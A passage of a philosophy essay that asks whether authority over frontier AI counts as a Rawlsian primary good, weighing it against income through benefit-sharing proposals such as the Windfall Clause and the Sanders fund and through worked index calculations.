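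A better reply to Singer, I think, would not depend on showing that the company itself belongs to the basic structure.

The directors get their authority from company, property and contract law, and these laws can belong to the basic structure even if the company does not. Freeman (2024), in *A Response to David Blankfein-Tabachnick & Kevin A. Kordana*, set out how far the difference principle applies to such laws. The two legal scholars hold that Rawls's principles should shape private law in general, including tort law, which deals with wrongs such as negligence. Freeman agreed with them about much of property and contract law but not about all torts. Assault and medical malpractice, for example, seemed to him to fall mainly under the first principle, because they impair people's ability to use their basic liberties.

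Freeman separated personal property, such as a home and belongings, from productive property, such as natural resources and means of production. The first principle protects the right to hold personal property, while the difference principle governs productive property and contracts made for economic purposes. He also held that the difference principle distributes economic powers and prerogatives as well as income and wealth. A frontier model and the data centres that run it are productive property in the ordinary sense, and a developer's agreements to sell access are economic contracts. So the rules that put nine directors in charge of them can be assessed by how they affect the least advantaged.

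This reply is compatible with much of Singer's position. Freeman thought the difference principle applies mainly to whole systems of economic rules, not to one law at a time, and that courts are badly placed to enforce it. A judge therefore could not use it to review one board's decision to shelve a release, but a legislature could use it to decide whether company law should give a board sole authority over such releases. The association objection successfully defends the directors' freedom to decide within just rules, but it does not show that the rules giving them that freedom are just.

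Freeman described the difference principle as distributing goods among economic agents who do their fair share in contributing to what society produces. In a country where AI systems do most of the work, many residents, perhaps including the neighbour, may have no job through which to contribute. Freeman's wording could exclude them, which would be harsh if they are willing to work, but his essay does not address the case.

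*Rawlsian Institutionalism and Business Ethics* (Berkey 2020) argues that much of the debate has mischaracterised the question of whether corporations are part of the basic structure. According to Westerstrand, Berkey focuses on whether a company's actions affect people's ability to live as free and equal citizens with the benefit of the primary goods. Westerstrand objects that this risks taking the theory further than Rawls would have accepted. Berkey's approach could give a developer's directors duties of justice without settling whether their seats are offices in Rawls's sense. It therefore helps the neighbour criticise the directors' conduct more than claim a share of their authority.

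### Control of a machine

Someone might object that if an AI system is only a machine, deciding what it does is more like operating a crane than holding an office. If controlling the system matters because the system affects people, then that control is power over people, and Rawls denied in 1975 that economic or political power is a primary good.

Controlling a thing can be a way of exercising authority over people. A canal's rules authorise a lock-keeper to decide which boat goes through first, and she exercises that authority by operating the gates. Similarly, when a developer's board restricts a model's cyber capabilities, it changes how a machine works and also decides what other people may do with it. The board's right to make this decision is a prerogative and not merely power, so the 1975 denial does not exclude it.

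The objection is correct about some kinds of control, which can spread very widely without creating any new offices. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter a copy. The developer then has no practical way to shut down the copies. A student who alters a copy decides how it behaves, though she may hold no position that gives her authority over anyone.

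### Scarcity

Primary goods are supposed to be things citizens need whatever their plan of life, but almost nobody can sit on the board of a frontier developer. If the imaginary country filled its nine board seats by lottery every four years, and nobody served twice, 135 of its forty million residents, or about one in 300,000, would have held a seat after sixty years. Everyone else would go without this good, and most of them would presumably still live well.

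Offices were scarce before AI, however, and Rawls still put their powers on his list of primary goods, even though a country has only one finance minister. His second principle allows authority to vary, so he cannot have meant that every citizen needs an equal amount of it. Authority over AI can also take smaller forms than a seat on the board, such as a place on a local panel that approves how the model is used in schools and clinics. A few thousand of these panels could give many more residents some authority during their lives.

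This answers the objection, but it makes control over frontier AI one instance of the authority citizens need, not a sixth primary good added to Rawls's five. Just as a person who needs income doesn't need it from any particular employer, a person who needs authority may find enough of it outside AI, as the neighbour might by chairing his hospital.

### Which holders qualify

Whether the three holders have the good also depends on which earlier reading of it is correct. Eyal equated it with political influence, and Freeman, in a 2007 book, equated it with the legal and institutional abilities that go with positions. Arnold included complex work along with authority and responsibility, while Hasan took it to concern how an institution divides authority among its roles.

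| Holder | Eyal | Freeman (2007) | Arnold | Hasan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and board | Only if the position brings political influence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Official who can restrict a model | Yes, within her remit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer whose rules need approval | Probably not | Yes, for the abilities her job requires | Yes, mainly for complexity | Little or none |
| Engineer who can settle some rules alone | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes, in those cases |

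The official has the primary good on every reading. She also works in one of the main political institutions, so even someone who limits the basic structure to legally coercive institutions should accept that she holds an office in Rawls's sense. Unless the company has given the engineer the final decision on something, her claim is weakest on Hasan's reading, which fits Rawls's wording best.

The chief executive and the board clearly hold authority, but it is disputed whether they hold it in one of the main institutions. On Singer's view, they do not. On Blanc and Al-Amoudi's criterion, the directors of a sole developer whose system runs the courts and banks would qualify, while the directors of one developer among several might not. Freeman's account of property and contract supports the more modest claim that, in both cases, the law assigning authority to the directors must satisfy the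 second principle. This is enough for Rawls's theory to require a justification of how that authority is distributed, even if the company remains an association in its daily decisions.

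## The view that sharing AI's income is enough

Rawls's theory requires a justification for how the law distributes authority over frontier AI. According to the income view, the distribution is justified if the people without authority get a good enough share of the income from AI. A defender of this view can deny that control over AI is a primary good, in which case people without it lack nothing that justice must make up for. Alternatively, a defender can accept that it is a primary good and claim that enough money compensates for lacking it. The resident who is content with her 100,000 dollars a year could give either defense.

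### What citizens need from AI

A man with kidney disease needs a drug that works, regardless of who approved the training run that led to it. Much of what people want from frontier AI is like this, including diagnoses, lessons, legal advice and cheaper goods. OpenAI has compared wider access to AI with the spread of literacy and electricity, according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, a summary of the company's policy proposals. People who need electricity rarely ask for a say in how the power company is run.

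Unified control may also make AI safer and more productive. Suppose the nine directors learn that their newest system is helping people break into hospital computers. They could withdraw it within hours, whereas a vote of forty million people would take weeks to organise. If sharing control slowed decisions and reduced the systems' output by a tenth, the yearly payment would fall to 90,000 dollars, and each resident would in effect pay 10,000 dollars a year for a say that many would never use.

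But this argument supports having few decision-makers and leaves open who should choose them. Nine people appointed by parliament could act just as quickly on a Friday night. A small group can also make a mistake that nobody else has the authority to stop, so unified control is not always safer.

Money is also easier to share than authority. Anyone can check how much each person receives, and Rawls wanted comparisons between people to rest on facts that everyone can see. Four trillion dollars divided equally among forty million people is 100,000 dollars each, which could go toward a boat or a doctorate. An equal share of control would be one vote in forty million, which would almost never change the result. The income view's best argument is probably that even a shepherd with no interest in AI can use the money, since a primary good should be useful whatever a person's plan of life. However,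 a vote for parliament is an equally small share of authority, and Rawls did not think a government could take it away in exchange for money.

Finally, few people want to run an AI developer, but many may still want a say in who does, just as many of those who don't want to sit in parliament, which is most people, still want to choose its members.

### Equal division as the benchmark

Rawls himself gives the income view some support. In practice he identified the least advantaged by their income, and his last defence of the difference principle also compares people by income and wealth. That defence appeals to reciprocity, the idea that people who do better out of social cooperation should not do so at the expense of those who do worse. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, explains that Rawls's benchmark is an equal division of income and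 wealth. Suppose a society has two groups of equal size and can choose among three tax systems, with these yearly incomes:

| Tax system | Less advantaged | More advantaged |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 40,000 dollars | 40,000 dollars |
| Best for the less advantaged | 60,000 dollars | 90,000 dollars |
| Highest average income | 55,000 dollars | 130,000 dollars |

Under equal division, taxes take everything extra that skilled people earn, so few people train for skilled work and everyone is fairly poor. Lowering the taxes helps both the more and the less advantaged until the less advantaged have 60,000 dollars. Rawls would stop there because further cuts would help the more advantaged at the expense of the less advantaged.

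Otsuka objects that society doesn't have to move along this path one step at a time. It could compare equal division directly with the highest average, and both groups would gain from that change too. Moving from the highest average to Rawls's preferred system would then cost each person in the more advantaged group 40,000 dollars. So mutual gain from an equal starting point does not by itself single out the difference principle, which Otsuka defends on other grounds. For the income view, the benchmark therefore does not determine how large the payments must be. A developer that offered a decent minimum could appeal to it just as well as one that offered the most it could afford.

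The comparison does not include authority. In the imaginary country, the directors and everyone else each receive 100,000 dollars, so by this measure nobody has gained at a neighbour's expense.

Rawls mentioned authority in passing, in two remarks that Otsuka quotes. In the first, he says that higher pay serves partly to encourage people to fill positions of responsibility. This fits the income view, because it treats office as work that people must be paid to do. In the second, he says that the more advantaged, who hold the positions of authority, are better placed to push society past the point where everyone gains. If he is right, people without authority have a reason to care who holds it, even when incomes are equal.

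### How benefit-sharing proposals work

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause in 2020. An AI developer would promise in advance to give away part of its profits if they became enormous relative to world output. If the threshold were 1 per cent of a world output of 100 trillion dollars, a developer with a yearly profit of 1.5 trillion would owe some fraction of the 500 billion above the threshold. The promise costs little to make early on, when such profits are a remote prospect. It leaves every decision about the AI systems with the developer.

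Several proposals from 2026 would share ownership of AI companies instead. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed a Public Wealth Fund, among other ideas that the company called early and exploratory. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, describes the fund as giving every citizen a stake in the growth that AI brings. It could invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI did not specify who would finance it. The company's paper also warned against AI that only a few people control and benefit from, so OpenAI did not treat income as the only concern.

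Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has been more specific about funding. Gardels reports that Altman suggested companies above a certain value pay an annual tax, in shares, of 2.5 per cent of their value. A fund that kept all the shares would own more than a fifth of each company after ten years. In July 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that Altman was floating a different plan, under which leading AI companies would give 5 per cent of their equity to a US sovereign fund.

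In *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, Hill and Menke valued that 5 per cent at about 800 billion dollars across six companies. They calculated that if the government sold a tenth of the shares each year and prices rose by 10 per cent a year, it would raise about 1.4 trillion dollars over ten years. That is about 410 dollars a year for each of roughly 340 million Americans, and the fund would be empty at the end of the ten years. Hill and Menke want a permanent fund like Norway's, which keeps its capital and spends from the returns.

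The government could also buy shares. *US officials explore an AI dividend for American households* (Chen, 2026) reported that senior officials were considering stakes in AI companies to share the gains with the public. As a precedent, the government paid 8.9 billion dollars for a stake of about 9.9 per cent in the chip maker Intel. It got no seat on Intel's board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

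Anthropic's plan is voluntary. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 per cent of the company's shares to a fund, subject to stockholder approval, and lets the board add 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline. Sultan and Shah's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* notes that the company had not disclosed the baseline. It is also unclear how the rises are counted. If the company's value tripled, that would be four rises if each is measured from the baseline, bringing the fund to 13 per cent, but only two if each is measured from the level of the last, bringing it to 9 per cent.

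The money might go to nonprofits or to particular groups of people, so no citizen would have a right to a payment. At the time of the October announcement, the developers had not decided who would choose the beneficiaries, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*.

In a 2024 podcast, Altman suggested giving everyone a slice of a future model's computing power, which they could use, sell or donate. If a farmer sold her slice to a hospital, it would be income in another form. If she used it herself, she would decide what the system worked on, but the developer would still decide what it refused to do.

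The largest of these proposals is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026. It would put half the stock of the biggest American AI companies into a public fund.

| Proposal | Who pays | What triggers payment | Who receives | Who makes the decisions about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Developers that sign | Profits above a share of world output | People in general | The developer |
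| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Left open | Left open | Every citizen | The developer, with some public input on how systems behave |
| Altman's 5 per cent plan | Leading AI companies | Adoption of the plan | The US public, through a fund | The developer, unless the shares carry votes |
| Sanders's bill | Shareholders of large AI companies | A one-time tax | Everyone in America | The developer, with a public commission voting half the stock |
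| Anthropic's fund | Anthropic's shareholders | Stockholder approval, then rises in value | Nonprofits or chosen groups | Anthropic |
| Shares of computing power | The developer | Left open | Everyone | The developer |

### The Sanders bill in figures

Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes a bill that would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent on AI companies' stock, which they would pay in shares. Fortune (2026) reported that it would apply to AI companies with more than 200 million dollars in annual sales. The senator's office estimates that half the stock is worth 7 trillion dollars, which values the companies together at 14 trillion. A dividend of 5 per cent on the fund would be 350 billion dollars a year, or about 1,030 dollars for each of 340 million people and roughly 4,100 dollars for a family of four.

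The source of the 350 billion is less clear. To raise it through a 5 per cent dividend, the companies would have to distribute 700 billion dollars a year across all their shares. Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* says that OpenAI and Anthropic both appear to have struggled to make a profit. Alternatively, the fund could sell 5 per cent of its shares each year, but its stake in each company would fall from 50 per cent to about 30 per cent after ten years.

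The bill would give the public income as well as some control over the companies. A commission of seven people, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's votes to block company decisions that hurt the public. If the fund sold shares to pay for the cheques, it would lose the votes attached to them.

If the same bill used non-voting shares, everyone would still get 1,030 dollars. On the income view, losing the votes would matter only if they affected how much the companies earned. The neighbour would probably prefer the original bill, although seven commissioners in Washington would not give him much personal authority either.

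The real sums are also far smaller than those in the imaginary country. To pay everyone in America 100,000 dollars a year from a 5 per cent dividend, the fund would need about 680 trillion dollars, nearly a hundred times Sanders's estimate. Prospect puts Norway's fund at more than 390,000 dollars per citizen, which would give each a 5 per cent dividend of about 19,500 dollars. The imaginary country is therefore a generous test of the income view, because if 100,000 dollars a year cannot answer the neighbour's complaint, the smaller payments in the current proposals cannot either.

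### The case from economic liberty

Some of Rawls's market-friendly readers think that most people will benefit from AI without a special fund. In *Rawls and the Market Economy*, Koppelman (2022) accepts Rawls's framework but argues that Rawls misunderstood modern capitalism. Koppelman favours a vigorous free market and a much more generous welfare state than America has. He says that producers keep only about 2 per cent of the social gains from new technology, because competition lowers prices and passes most of the benefit to consumers. If that held for AI, producers would keep $20 billion of every $1 trillion in gains. A fund that took half of the producers' share would have $10 billion to distribute, while $980 billion would already have gone to other people.

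This argument is hard to combine with the one for unified control. The nine directors have no competitors, so nothing forces them to lower their prices, and they might keep much more than 2 per cent.

Koppelman also responds to Rawls's fear that a small class of owners will dominate everyone else. He thinks the most productive capital today is human capital, meaning people's own skills, so workers depend less on the owners of machines than they once did. That may be true of the economy he was writing about. But if AI systems did most of a country's work, workers would earn much less from their skills and the systems' owners would earn much more, so Rawls's fear would again be reasonable.

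In *Free Market Fairness* (2012), the political philosopher John Tomasi goes further and changes the list of basic liberties. Rawls protected personal property and free choice of occupation, but not the ownership of a business. Tomasi adds the freedom to start and run a business, own productive property and make a wide range of contracts, because people shape their lives partly through these choices. One of his examples is a woman who opens a dog-grooming shop. He keeps the difference principle but interprets it as favouring the institutions that leave the poorest workers with the most wealth under their own control, and he gives less weight to authority in the workplace.

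Tomasi's position supports the income view in two ways. If owning and running a company is a basic liberty, the state needs a strong reason to take control from the directors, and a 50 per cent tax on their company's stock would be hard to defend. And if the poorest should have as much wealth as possible, a large payment is the right kind of benefit to give them.

Yet Tomasi's reason for valuing economic liberty fits badly with the claim that income is enough. The dog groomer could perhaps earn more as an employee, but Tomasi thinks that running her own shop matters apart from the money. If so, the neighbour may also have a reason to want some control apart from the money. Tomasi could reply that the neighbour should be free to start a rival company, and that this freedom doesn't entitle him to a say in the existing one. That reply is reasonable where starting a rival is possible, but it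 would not help much in a country where one company already had all the chips and electricity a rival would need.

### What a measure of income leaves out

Suppose the directors offer to raise the yearly payment to 100,500 dollars if parliament abolishes the only agency that can order them to shut a system down. If income measures how well off people are, the residents should accept, because the extra 500 dollars counts as a gain and the loss of the agency does not count. This is the main objection to the income view. A defender cannot simply point to Rawls's practice, because the link Rawls assumed between income and authority fails in the imaginary country.

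She might say that the agency protects people's incomes, since a dangerous system could ruin the economy. This will often be true, and then she has a good reason to reject the offer. But on her view the agency is worth only what it adds to income. If abolishing it would cost each resident an expected 499 dollars, she would have to recommend abolition for a net gain of one dollar each.

She could also stop using income as a stand-in for authority and argue that money can get people whatever they would have wanted control for. That claim needs evidence, as does its opposite. The usual reply is that a large enough income buys exit, influence and AI systems of one's own.

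### What a large income can buy

The neighbour can refuse a job at the company, but he must still deal with courts and banks that run its system. With 100,000 dollars a year he could emigrate, but the payment would stop if it depended on residence, and his new country might run the same systems. Exit is therefore worth more to someone with a complaint about an employer or a product than to someone with a complaint about public institutions.

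Money can buy some influence. Ten thousand residents giving 1,000 dollars each could raise ten million dollars for a campaign to change the law, which people struggling to pay their rent could not easily do. Buying shares is a less reliable way to gain influence. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes a class of Anthropic stock that gives the founders 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote but no claim on profits. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of the company's stock and Google 13.4 per cent, in a class that has no vote on general matters. If two of the world's richest companies can together own more than a quarter of a developer without a general vote, the neighbour is unlikely to get one by investing his savings.

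Zinner adds that suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares do not. These rights are a form of influence, but hardly anyone can become a major supplier of computing equipment. Rawls also wanted to limit the political influence that money can buy, so the income view cannot rely too heavily on that influence and remain Rawlsian.

Having one's own AI system is more promising. The neighbour could run a published model on his own computer and decide how it behaved, although the courts would go on using the directors' system. He would need a great many partners to build something comparable to a frontier developer. Zinner reports that about 70.7 billion dollars of Anthropic's contractual commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, fall due within a single year. If all forty million residents shared a bill of that size, each would pay about 1,770 dollars, less than 2 per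 cent of a year's income. If one in ten joined, each would pay about 17,700 dollars, and if only one in a hundred did, each would pay about 177,000 dollars, more than the whole payment each receives in a year.

So a large income could buy the residents an AI developer of their own, provided that enough of them joined, someone would sell them the chips and the law allowed a second company. If each member could vote on what the new systems did, that would resolve the neighbour's complaint. But the money would have helped him by buying a share of control, and no income could buy that share if the law reserved frontier AI for the first company.

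## The view that authority over AI is weighed together with income

The index view counts control over frontier AI as a good in its own right, separate from income, but applies the difference principle to both together. Its defenders therefore have a good reason, which defenders of the income view lack, to keep an agency that can shut down a dangerous system even if the agency doesn't protect people's incomes. A resident without control lacks something that matters, though enough extra income may still justify the arrangement.

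### Authority under the difference principle

Rawls directly supports this view, since he applied the second principle to differences in authority as well as income. In *A Theory of Justice*, he also ruled out justifying either kind of inequality by adding up different people's gains and losses. The nine directors therefore cannot defend their authority by arguing that they enjoy it more than the residents miss it. They have to show that the residents are better off, and one way is to point to the residents' incomes. A woman who loses some say and gains $20,000 may be better off on balance.

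Rawls's 1982 essay "Social Unity and Primary Goods" also supports this view. There he used the simplest form of the difference principle, which covers only income and wealth, and said that this form presumably could not settle the choice between private property democracy and democratic socialism. He assumed that the choice depends on how much weight to give authority, income and the social bases of self-respect. Who should control a country's AI company is a smaller question of the same kind, so on Rawls's account income alone is unlikely to settle it.

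The index needs weights only for the least advantaged. Rawls proposed taking the standpoint of a representative person from that group and asking which combination of goods it would be rational for her to prefer. For everyone else, it is enough to know that they are better off. In the country with nine directors, the directors have the same income as the residents and more authority, so they are better off whatever the weights.

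The representative person weighs authority by what citizens need it for, not by how strongly any of them wants it. This follows the reasoning in Rawls's 1982 essay, where he imagined one person who is satisfied with milk, bread and beans and another who is distraught without expensive wines. The wine lover has no claim to a larger income, because citizens are responsible for adjusting their aims to the share of goods they can expect.

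### Authority at work

Freeman and Arnold have both used the difference principle this way to argue about workplace authority. Freeman, for example, weighed unskilled workers' higher wages against their managers' greater control over them.

Freeman also holds that the difference principle requires society to maximise the position of the less advantaged relative to the more advantaged, not their absolute position. Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kordana dispute this. If Freeman is right, a loss of authority is harder to make up for. Suppose workers' and managers' pay both rose by a quarter while the managers took over shift scheduling. The workers would have more money, but would be no closer to the managers in pay and further behind them in authority.

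Arnold's *The difference principle at work* (2012) applies the principle to jobs and counts authority, responsibility and complexity among the goods it governs. A division of labour that reserves all the planning for a few people therefore needs the same kind of justification as a difference in pay. A warehouse, for example, might employ one planner and twenty packers who earn 30,000 dollars each. If the packers took turns at planning, output might fall and their pay might drop by 4 per cent, to 28,800 dollars. Someone who looked only at income would keep the planner, but someone who also counted authority would have to ask whether a regular turn at planning is worth 1,200 dollars a year to a packer, which it may well be.

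As Celentano concluded, Rawls did not put control of the workplace in the index, so this is an extension of his theory. Extending it from the warehouse to AI is also difficult, because each packer would plan about one day in twenty, but nobody in a country of forty million could have such a large share of the decisions about AI.

How much authority a resident would gain depends on what authority means. If it means being able to change a result alone, one vote in forty million is worth almost nothing, and no reform could give the residents much. But if it means having a recognised part in a decision under public rules, an equal vote on who runs the company may be worth a good deal even though it never breaks a tie. Most people seem to value their vote for parliament in this way, and this meaning also fits Hasan's reading of the good as a matter of how institutions divide authority. The index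 view is plausible for AI only if authority means something like this, as the next example assumes.

### A worked comparison

A second invented country must choose who will control its AI systems. Under concentrated control, one company's directors make every decision, and the least advantaged residents receive 90,000 dollars a year. Their only role is to comment on the company's rules before the directors adopt them. Under shared control, the residents elect most of the board and take turns on local panels that decide how schools and clinics use the systems. Decisions take longer and the company earns less, so the least advantaged receive 60,000 dollars a year.

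Let the income score be the yearly payment in thousands of dollars, and let authority run from 0, for no part in any decision, to 100. Suppose the least advantaged have 5 points of authority under concentrated control and 40 under shared control. The simplest index is a weighted average:

index = (1 − w) × income + w × authority

Here w is the weight on authority, between 0 and 1. The table compares two versions of this average with three other rules.

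| Rule | Concentrated control (90 and 5) | Shared control (60 and 40) | Better for the least advantaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of 0.8 on income and 0.2 on authority | 73 | 56 | Concentrated |
| Equal weights | 47.5 | 50 | Shared |
| Income multiplied by authority | 450 | 2,400 | Shared |
| The lower of the two scores | 5 | 40 | Shared |
| At least 20 authority, then weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | Excluded | 56 | Shared |

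With a weighted average, the two arrangements tie when 90 − 85w = 60 − 20w, so w = 30/65, or about 0.46. Concentrated control is better for the least advantaged when w is lower than this, and shared control is better when w is higher.

With equal weights, the index narrowly favours shared control. If the company raised the yearly payment from 90,000 dollars to anything above 95,000, the index would favour concentrated control again. So treating authority as a distinct good, even one with the same weight as income, does not rule out making up for the lack of it with money.

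Raising the weight on authority increases the compensation required, but some sum is always enough as long as income has any weight in the average. At a weight of 0.9, the payment would have to exceed 375,000 dollars, and at 0.99, about 3.5 million. A person who thinks that no sum would be enough needs a different kind of index, or a principle applied before the index.

The weights depend partly on the scale used to measure authority. If authority ran from 0 to 1,000 instead, the same arrangements would score 50 and 400, and the weight at which they tie would fall from 0.46 to about 0.08, although nothing in the country had changed. Shared control would still cost each of these residents 30,000 dollars a year. The choice depends on whether it would be rational for someone with 90,000 dollars and almost no say to give up a third of her income for an elected board and a turn on a panel. Rawls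 told us to ask that question, and the arithmetic only shows what follows from an answer.

### Which kind of index fits authority

A weighted average treats income and authority as substitutes at a constant rate. At equal weights, a point of authority is worth 1,000 dollars both to someone who has 5 points and to someone who has 80. This would be reasonable if people wanted authority only for what it gets them and money could get them the same things. A farmer might want a say in how her bank's AI system works only because she worries that it will wrongly refuse her a loan. If the bank had to pay her for every such mistake, she might not mind having no say.

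In 1982, Rawls described the purpose of authority as letting people exercise their self-governing and social capacities. Offices unrelated to AI can also serve that purpose, but a payment can't. Authority over something else is therefore a better substitute for authority over AI than money is, and the index of primary goods should count all the authority that people can expect, whether on town councils, in trade unions or on school boards.

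Including these other offices can change the result. If the least advantaged in the second country then had 35 points of authority under concentrated control and 50 under shared control, equal weights would favour concentrated control by 62.5 to 55. The case for sharing control over AI is weaker where other institutions already spread authority widely, and stronger where AI systems have taken over most of the decisions those institutions used to make. One man's seat at his local hospital makes little difference, since the index measures what people in his position can generally expect.

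Multiplying the two scores makes each point of authority worth more income when residents have less authority. With only 5 points, residents under concentrated control would need 480,000 dollars a year to match shared control, and with none, no income would be enough. This fits the thought that the first bit of authority matters most, such as a right to make a human official reconsider a decision. The ranking also stays the same if we change the units of either score. But the result depends heavily on whether residents have no authority or very little. If the directors granted a token right worth one point, compensation would become possible again, at 2.4 million dollars a year per resident.

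Taking the lower of the two scores treats income and authority as complements, like left and right shoes. Some facts support this. A seat on a panel is of little use to a woman whose two jobs always keep her from attending, and a large income is less useful where the directors' system decides which purchases the banks will approve. Under this rule, no payment can reverse the result, because the score for concentrated control stays at 5 however rich the residents become.

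The rule ranks a resident with 90,000 dollars and 5 points of authority no higher than one with 5,000 dollars and 5 points, though hardly anyone would be indifferent between those two lives. Its results also depend heavily on the units of measurement. If income were scored in units of 20,000 dollars, the residents' income scores would be 4.5 under concentrated control and 3 under shared control, their authority scores would stay the same, and concentrated control would win. Anyone using the rule to argue against compensation would have to explain why 5 points of authority correspond to 5,000 dollars and not to 100,000.

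A required minimum avoids the worst of these results. It lets income count above the minimum, without forcing a country to give up any amount of income for more authority. For example, the second country might leave the directors in charge but give an elected panel a veto over new releases. If this left the least advantaged with 85,000 dollars and 20 points of authority, just enough to meet the minimum, the arrangement would score 72 with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, compared with 56 for shared control. A minimum can therefore prevent residents from being left nearly powerless, as they are under concentrated control, without requiring that they elect the whole board.

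A minimum of 20 points also fits what Rawls wrote about lexical orders. Rawls thought a requirement could come first only if it was limited and definite enough to be met, since otherwise the later requirements would never apply. An unlimited priority for authority would fail this test, because a country could always give up a little more income for a little more authority.

It is less clear what justifies the minimum. One could argue that people need enough authority to stop a decision that would ruin their lives, or enough to use the capacities Rawls mentioned at least some of the time. These are good reasons to give a small amount of authority great weight, but they don't yet show that no sum of money could compensate a person who falls one point short of the minimum. Someone who holds that view has stopped weighing the two goods at that point. Authority's place on Rawls's list doesn't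 justify putting this much of it ahead of income, so she needs a further argument, perhaps from fair opportunity or political equality.

I think the most plausible of these is an index in which authority grows more valuable as it becomes scarce. It explains why a right to comment is poor compensation for having no other say, without implying that people are indifferent to whether they live on 5,000 dollars or 90,000. Income can compensate for lost authority in most cases, but the amount required rises steeply as authority becomes scarcer. A minimum level of authority may be a useful simplification, because a legislature can check whether people have a veto more easily than it can calculate that amount.

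### Whether anyone can construct the index

In *The Indexing Problem Part One*, Wolff (2013) argued that the parties in the original position need an index to choose between sets of principles when one would give them more income but less power. He thought Rawls glossed over this problem by appealing to intuition.

Economists raised a more technical difficulty. Plott (1978), in *Rawls's Theory of Justice*, presented an impossibility result for the theory. Results of this kind come from social choice theory, which studies how to combine several rankings into one, and a short proof with two goods shows how they can arise. It needs three assumptions:

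1. The index ranks every pair of combinations, and its rankings are consistent with each other.
2. More of one good, with no less of the other, is always better.
3. Only the order of the amounts of each good matters, so the size of the difference between two amounts has no meaning.

Suppose the index ranks 90 income and 5 authority above 60 income and 40 authority. By the third assumption, this ranking depends only on the fact that the first combination has more income and less authority, so the index must rank every such pair the same way. For example, it must rank 60,001 dollars and no authority above 60,000 dollars and 100 points of authority. The combination with more income always ranks higher, however small the gain in income and however large the loss of authority. If the index ranked the original pair the other way round, the combination with more authority would always rank higher.

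A tie is also impossible. If 90 and 5 tied with 60 and 40, then by the same reasoning 90 and 6 would also tie with 60 and 40. That would make 90 and 5 tie with 90 and 6, which contradicts the second assumption. One good therefore has to dominate completely. This resembles the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, in which reasonable-looking conditions imply that one voter's preferences determine the result.

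The proof does not apply to the weighted averages in the table because they violate its third assumption. They treat a difference of 30,000 dollars as larger than a difference of one dollar. Differences in authority are harder to measure, but people can still judge that replacing a right to comment with a veto is a larger change than adding a second public hearing each year. If people can make such judgements, an index that balances the two goods is possible. The proof shows that a ranking of amounts alone does not provide enough information to weigh authority against income.

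In *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle*, Gibbard (1979) objected that Rawls gave no adequate directions for constructing the index. He proposed a version of the difference principle that replaces the index with a partial ordering of people's prospects for opportunities. A partial ordering leaves some pairs unranked. In the simplest version, one combination is better than another only if it has at least as much of both goods and more of one. Shared control, with 60 and 40, would then be better than an arrangement with 55 and 30, but neither better nor worse than concentrated control. Neither the directors nor the neighbour could claim that their preferred arrangement was more just. That result may be correct, but the country would still have no basis for choosing between the two.

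Gibbard also showed that the version of the difference principle that uses income alone can conflict with the Pareto principle, under which a change is an improvement if everyone prefers it. Adding authority to the index does not remove the conflict, as a two-person example shows. Ana cares mostly about having a say, and Ben cares mostly about money.

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Lowest index (weights of 0.8 and 0.2) |
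|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | 60 income, 40 authority | 90 income, 5 authority | 56 |
| Second plan | 90 income, 5 authority | 61 income, 40 authority | 56.8 |

Both prefer the first plan because it gives each the good they value more. But the difference principle selects the second, because the worse-off person has a slightly higher index under it. The conflict arises because the index applies the same weights to two people who value the goods differently.

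Rawls replied to Gibbard in a footnote to his 1982 essay that he did not regard the conflict as serious, because the Pareto principle is subordinate in his theory and he had other reasons for comparing people by primary goods. This reply is consistent with his treatment of the wine lover, since the index measures what citizens need rather than what pleases them. It is harder to accept when the index favours a plan that both Ana and Ben reject. In practice, a government could often avoid the problem by letting people choose between a better-paid position and one with more authority, as workers do when they decline a promotion. It could not easily offer people such a choice about control over a single AI system that everyone has to live with.

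The philosopher Charles Taylor, in *The diversity of goods*, rejected the search for a single measure for political decisions. He argued that goods such as welfare, rights and self-government are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit can express them all, and that theories which seem to offer exact calculation do so by leaving out whatever they cannot calculate. His example of a neglected good is citizen self-rule, which he thought most of us value partly because deciding our own fate together is a higher way of life than being the subjects of "even an enlightened despotism". The neighbour could object to nine generous directors controlling AI for much the same reason.

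But Taylor also accepted that each of us has to meet all these demands in a single life, and so must put them in some order. A country choosing between concentrated and shared control has to do the same, whether or not it writes the order down as a formula. Taylor's argument is a reason not to treat a score of 73 as a discovery about what is good for the residents. It is weaker against Rawls, who offered the index only as a public standard that people with different values could accept.

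Rawls thought the index of primary goods could be rough. In the 1982 essay, he wrote that the original position settles only the general form of the index and certain limits on the weights, and that later stages, such as legislation, can fill in the details as more information becomes available. The resulting shares need only match people's sense of justice closely enough for them to cooperate willingly. Yet in *A Theory of Justice* he had called the assignment of weights an essential part of a conception of justice, and had described a conception that leaves them to intuition as "but half a conception". By that earlier requirement, the index view is incomplete until it specifies how to weigh authority over AI against income.

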